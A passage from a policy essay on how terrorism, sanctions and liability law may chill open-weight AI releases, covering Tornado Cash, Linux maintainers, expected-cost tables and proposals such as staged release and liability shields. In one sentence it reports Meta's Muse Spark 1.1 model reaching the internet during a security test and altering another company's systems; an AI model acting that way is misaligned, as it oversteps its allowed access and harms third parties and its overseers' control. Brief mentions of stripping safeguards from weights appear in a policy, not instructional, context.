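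Aid workers are a closer comparison, since they face the same material-support laws as developers. *Pilot Empirical Survey Study on the Impact of Counterterrorism Measures* (Burniske and Modirzadeh, 2017) received about 500 replies from people in nearly 50 countries. Sixty-nine percent said counterterrorism measures had chilled or curtailed their work, 19 percent said the measures had not changed it, and 9 percent said it had improved. Thirty-eight percent said their organisation had abandoned, altered or stopped activities because of the laws. Only a third called themselves very or extremely familiar with those laws.

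The researchers sent the survey to a working group of about 110 people, to some 175 organisations and through professional networks, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Aid organisations in parts of Somalia or Syria may also be unable to reach civilians without dealing with a listed group, while most developers can publish a model without dealing with anyone. A similar reaction is therefore more likely among AI companies that offer training or technical support in such places than among those that only publish models.

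### Banks, code hosts and Linux

Most developers depend on other companies to store their files, rent them computers and handle their money. Because each customer brings in little money, these companies may find it cheaper to drop a risky customer than to investigate. Banks have done this to charities. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* reported that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services, and 37 percent had delayed transfers. According to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*, banks had closed the accounts of 6 percent and refused to open accounts for 10 percent.

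Scott Paul of Oxfam America explained the incentive by saying that regulators "impose steep penalties for undercompliance but none for overcompliance". The network represents charities and has an interest in the result, and money-laundering rules explain some of the banks' caution. The network found that 42 percent of the nonprofits carried cash when they could not send money in time, and cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer. Similarly, if a cautious host deleted a lawful model, its developer might publish the weights through BitTorrent, and then no company could remove the file or count its users.

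After the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency-mixing program, in August 2022, GitHub removed the program's main code repository and its principal developers' accounts, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. GitHub restored the repository after the Treasury explained in September that publishing the code was lawful. EFF represented Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who republished the code for teaching and research. A federal judge who upheld the sanctions rejected EFF's argument about a chilling effect because programmers could still analyse the code and teach with it. Programmers may still have been afraid, even though they had less legal reason to be than they might have thought.

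Researchers have better data on users than on programmers. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that Tornado Cash's transaction volume on the Ethereum network fell by about 72 percent after the listing. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that volume fell by more than 90 percent within a month on Ethereum and on each of two other networks. Activity had not revived by June 2025, three months after the Treasury removed the program from its list. The studies disagree about the money held in the program's pools. The first found that net deposits recovered in most pools, while the second found that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months.

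*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that some users probably switched to a rival service, and that Ethermine, the mining pool that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them. Several large firms that assemble Ethereum transactions kept including those from Tornado Cash until August 2023, when a trial judge ruled for the Treasury. Brownworth and colleagues found that the firms then began to exclude them, seemingly because the law had become clearer.

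These figures probably overstate what would happen to open-weight models. Every use of Tornado Cash by an American was a forbidden transaction. The program also works badly with few users, whereas a model on a laptop works just as well if nobody else uses it.

The Linux kernel is a better guide to how a software project treats its contributors. Volunteers and company engineers maintain different parts of the kernel, which is the core of an operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers. He cited "compliance requirements" without explaining them. Another senior developer later said the lawyers' advice concerned people who worked for companies under American sanctions.

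The project kept the removed maintainers' code, and anyone in Russia could still download the kernel. An AI laboratory might similarly keep publishing weights for everyone while refusing code or requests for help from people connected with sanctioned companies. This would lower its legal risk but shut out some engineers who had done nothing wrong. The episode involved only a dozen people in one project, though, and no one has counted others who left or never joined.

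### What a tiny risk costs

The same legal risk can matter differently to a small laboratory and a large one. Suppose the small one has $4 million in the bank and expects a release to bring in $500,000 of consulting work, while the large one has $40 billion and expects $100 million of extra business. Suppose also that each faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a court case after a terrorist attack, that defending a case costs $3 million, and that one case in 20 ends in treble damages of $150 million. These odds probably overstate the risk for a developer that knows of no terrorist user.

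The large laboratory's expected cost is $3,000 for defending a case ($3 million ÷ 1,000) and $7,500 for losing one ($150 million ÷ 20,000). The small laboratory would have only $1 million left after paying its lawyers, so damages would add only $50 to its expected cost ($1 million ÷ 20,000).

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of defending a case | $3,000 | $3,000 |
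| Expected cost of losing one | $50 | $7,500 |
| Total | $3,050 | $10,500 |
| Total as a share of the release's value | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Share of its money that one successful defence would use up | 75% | Under 0.01% |

Based on these averages, neither laboratory should hesitate to publish. The small laboratory's total is lower only because its bankruptcy would leave victims to bear most of their losses. For the same reason, the threat of treble damages does little to deter a company with no money.

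But a single lawsuit could ruin the small laboratory's founders even if they won, so they might pay a law firm $50,000 for advice before publishing. That is about 16 times the expected cost of the lawsuits, but only a tenth of what the release is worth to them. For a volunteer who earns nothing from a release, the price of legal advice alone could be a reason not to publish.

Prison is different again because a company cannot serve an employee's sentence. If an engineer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a ten-year sentence, her average expected time in prison would be 53 minutes. Few people would find that reassuring, and one worried engineer may be enough to delay a release.

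The large laboratory could instead keep the weights and sell access to the model. If that would earn $99 million of the $100 million, publishing is worth only an extra $1 million. Victims' lawyers also prefer rich defendants. If this preference made a lawsuit ten times more likely, the expected cost would rise to $105,000, about a tenth of the extra benefit. A large company may therefore stop publishing because publishing gains it little, even though it could easily survive a lawsuit.

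A credible warning about a terrorist user changes the calculation. Suppose that ignoring the warning raises the chance of a case to 1 in 20 and the chance of losing it to 1 in 10. The large laboratory's expected cost would rise to $900,000. If publishing the weights is worth an extra $1 million a year, suspending downloads for a week to investigate would cost only about $20,000, so the law gives the company a strong incentive to act on a specific danger that it can do something about.

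### Does the law discourage testing?

In the test case, the victims' lawyers would use the company's own results on explosives against it. They would have no such evidence against a rival that had published an equally dangerous model without testing it. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a laboratory not to run the tests, or not to write down the results.

American internet law once had a similar problem. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. Prodigy was worse off for trying to remove harmful posts, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove this penalty.

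Some terrorism laws discourage testing more than others. A developer that never tests its model may be safer under the British funding offence, which depends on what information the defendant had. Test results matter less in an American prosecution for material support, where the main question would be whether the developer had dealt with a terrorist group.

Avoiding tests could backfire in a negligence suit, because the victims could point out that leading laboratories test their models. Test records can also help the defence. The company in the test case could use them to show that it checked its model, found that it helped less than an expert would, and weighed this before publishing. A developer that ran no tests would also have trouble claiming surprise if outsiders had already published poor results for similar models.

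These laws may be more likely to make developers' documentation vague than to stop them from testing. In January 2026, the study *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters of their descriptions included some safety information, but many of the warnings said only that a model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. The amount of detail depended on the developer's habits and was almost unrelated to the model's popularity. The study doesn't show that lawyers caused the vagueness, although a cautious lawyer would probably prefer it.

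Congress could reduce the problem by limiting how plaintiffs may use safety tests. American courts already follow a similar rule about repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because otherwise shops might leave steps broken. Victims of an attack would object, with some reason, that a developer's test results may be their only evidence of what it knew. A better rule might protect a company that acted on a danger it found, but not one that hid it.

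### Developers abroad

American law can deter an American laboratory from publishing a model, yet leave similar models just as easy to get. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (August 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. Developers had made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The article argues that restricting American releases would shift users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

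This argument is strongest for a model that is no better than its foreign rivals. If a terrorist group can already download an equally helpful Chinese model, withholding an American one gives the public almost no protection. The argument is much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no public model can yet do, because withholding it would at least delay access to that capability.

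Foreign developers also have reason to care about American law if they want American customers, chips or bank accounts. Days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused the company of copying capabilities from Anthropic's Fable by training on its answers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that the government could consider "sanctions and Entity List designations" over such copying. His threat concerned copying and intellectual property, not what terrorists might do with Moonshot's weights.

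### Punishing the person who alters the model

Congress or Parliament could punish people who deliberately prepare a model for attackers, instead of stretching existing terrorism laws to reach the original developer. Jonathan Hall suggested that Britain consider an offence limited to specially designed models. This would create very little legal risk for ordinary developers, but it would probably not cover models whose safeguards somebody had removed for every subject.

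A ban on removing safeguards would catch more people than a narrow offence, but it would also criminalise useful work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that commercial models often refuse to help security experts test computer systems, even with the owner's permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work. A narrow offence with a defence for research would therefore be better.

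### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Other proposals focus on the companies that store models or rent out the computers that run them. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government test open models as well as closed ones and ban those that fail. He argues that the government could enforce a ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

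The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop law-abiding Americans while wrongdoers abroad downloaded the files anyway. MacCarthy replies that gun laws are useful even though some criminals still get guns, and that driving a model underground would deter many users. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies, and hopes for an agreement with China.

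Like controls on computing power, MacCarthy's plan could hinder a terrorist group that wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but not one with a small model on a laptop. Somebody will probably still have a copy to share after Hugging Face deletes the original. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but agrees that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse.

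Any duty to remove dangerous models should also take account of how some banks closed charities' accounts to avoid liability under terrorism-financing laws. If the law fined Hugging Face for leaving up one dangerous model but not for deleting a hundred harmless ones, the site would delete too many. Congress could require removal only after a specific, credible notice and let developers appeal.

### Tests before release

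The US government had a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models in 2026, but MacCarthy wrote in August that it apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and foreign. Few details of the scheme were public. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, against proposals to restrict Chinese open models. He calls the scheme "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to take part could face export controls or other intervention.

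MacCarthy finds this odd and gives Meta as an example. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version. In his view, planning to publish a model's weights is no reason to let it skip the testing that its closed predecessor needed.

Critics say that testing an open model is pointless because someone can remove its safeguards minutes after release. MacCarthy replies that people can also weaken closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This only partly answers the critics, since a company can stop an abusive customer from fine-tuning its model but cannot withdraw published weights. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it built worst-case versions of gpt-oss-120b before publishing it.

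Anthropic wants the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. According to Mishcon de Reya, critics suspect a rich laboratory of using safety to burden its competitors. The firm thinks that the exemption is a genuine attempt to meet this objection, but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. It also doubts that keeping weights closed offers more than temporary protection, because capabilities spread and thieves can steal models.

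A test requirement would let developers know in advance what they had to do, which the threat of a terrorism prosecution does not. But if the government could block a release after a failed test, the requirement would amount to licensing and raise the same First Amendment objections.

### Shields for careful developers

Several proposals would limit developers' liability. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends protection that varies with risk, so the developer of an educational tool would have broad immunity if a stranger misused it. It also recommends voluntary federal guidelines with a checklist of tests to run before release. But victims of a bombing will rarely have reason to sue the maker of an educational tool. Liability protection would matter most to developers of powerful general models, and Congress would be least willing to give it to them.

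In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma start from the principle that open developers should face no greater liability than closed ones. They also want liability to fall on organisations rather than individual contributors, who often cannot know how others will use their work. They criticise SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because it would have made developers answer for altered copies they could not monitor.

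Nobel and colleagues prefer the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. The exclusion would help the university team with its Hausa translator, but probably not the company in the test case if it published its model to win customers.

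Nobel and colleagues would also give people who deploy a model a duty to inquire that grows with the risk of what they are doing. Someone who ignored a danger that the documentation clearly described could face more liability. That would give developers a reason to write specific warnings, which the study of model descriptions found lacking.

Congress could combine these ideas by protecting a developer from victims' suits if it had tested its model, published the main results and responded to credible warnings. The developer could then use its test records in its defence. Critics such as Atkinson, who thinks open developers should meet the same standards as everyone else, could fairly ask why victims should go uncompensated so that the public can have free models. One answer is to compensate them from a public fund, like the one Congress created in 1986 when it limited lawsuits over childhood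 vaccines.

### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model further only as they show it is safe. They argue that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under their approach, a developer might first give access to selected testers, then to approved researchers, and publish the weights only if the results were good.

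R Street Institute warns that vetting people takes staff and time, delays research, and depends on judgements that may be biased or wrong, so some bad actors will still get through. Once someone leaks the weights, vetting can no longer control who gets them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

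Current law gives a company little reason to accept these burdens. A developer that approves applicants learns their names, so it could be held liable for admitting someone on a sanctions list. The export rules also treat a staged release less favourably than an immediate one. Congress could correct this by protecting developers that check their early users in good faith, at least until they publish the weights.
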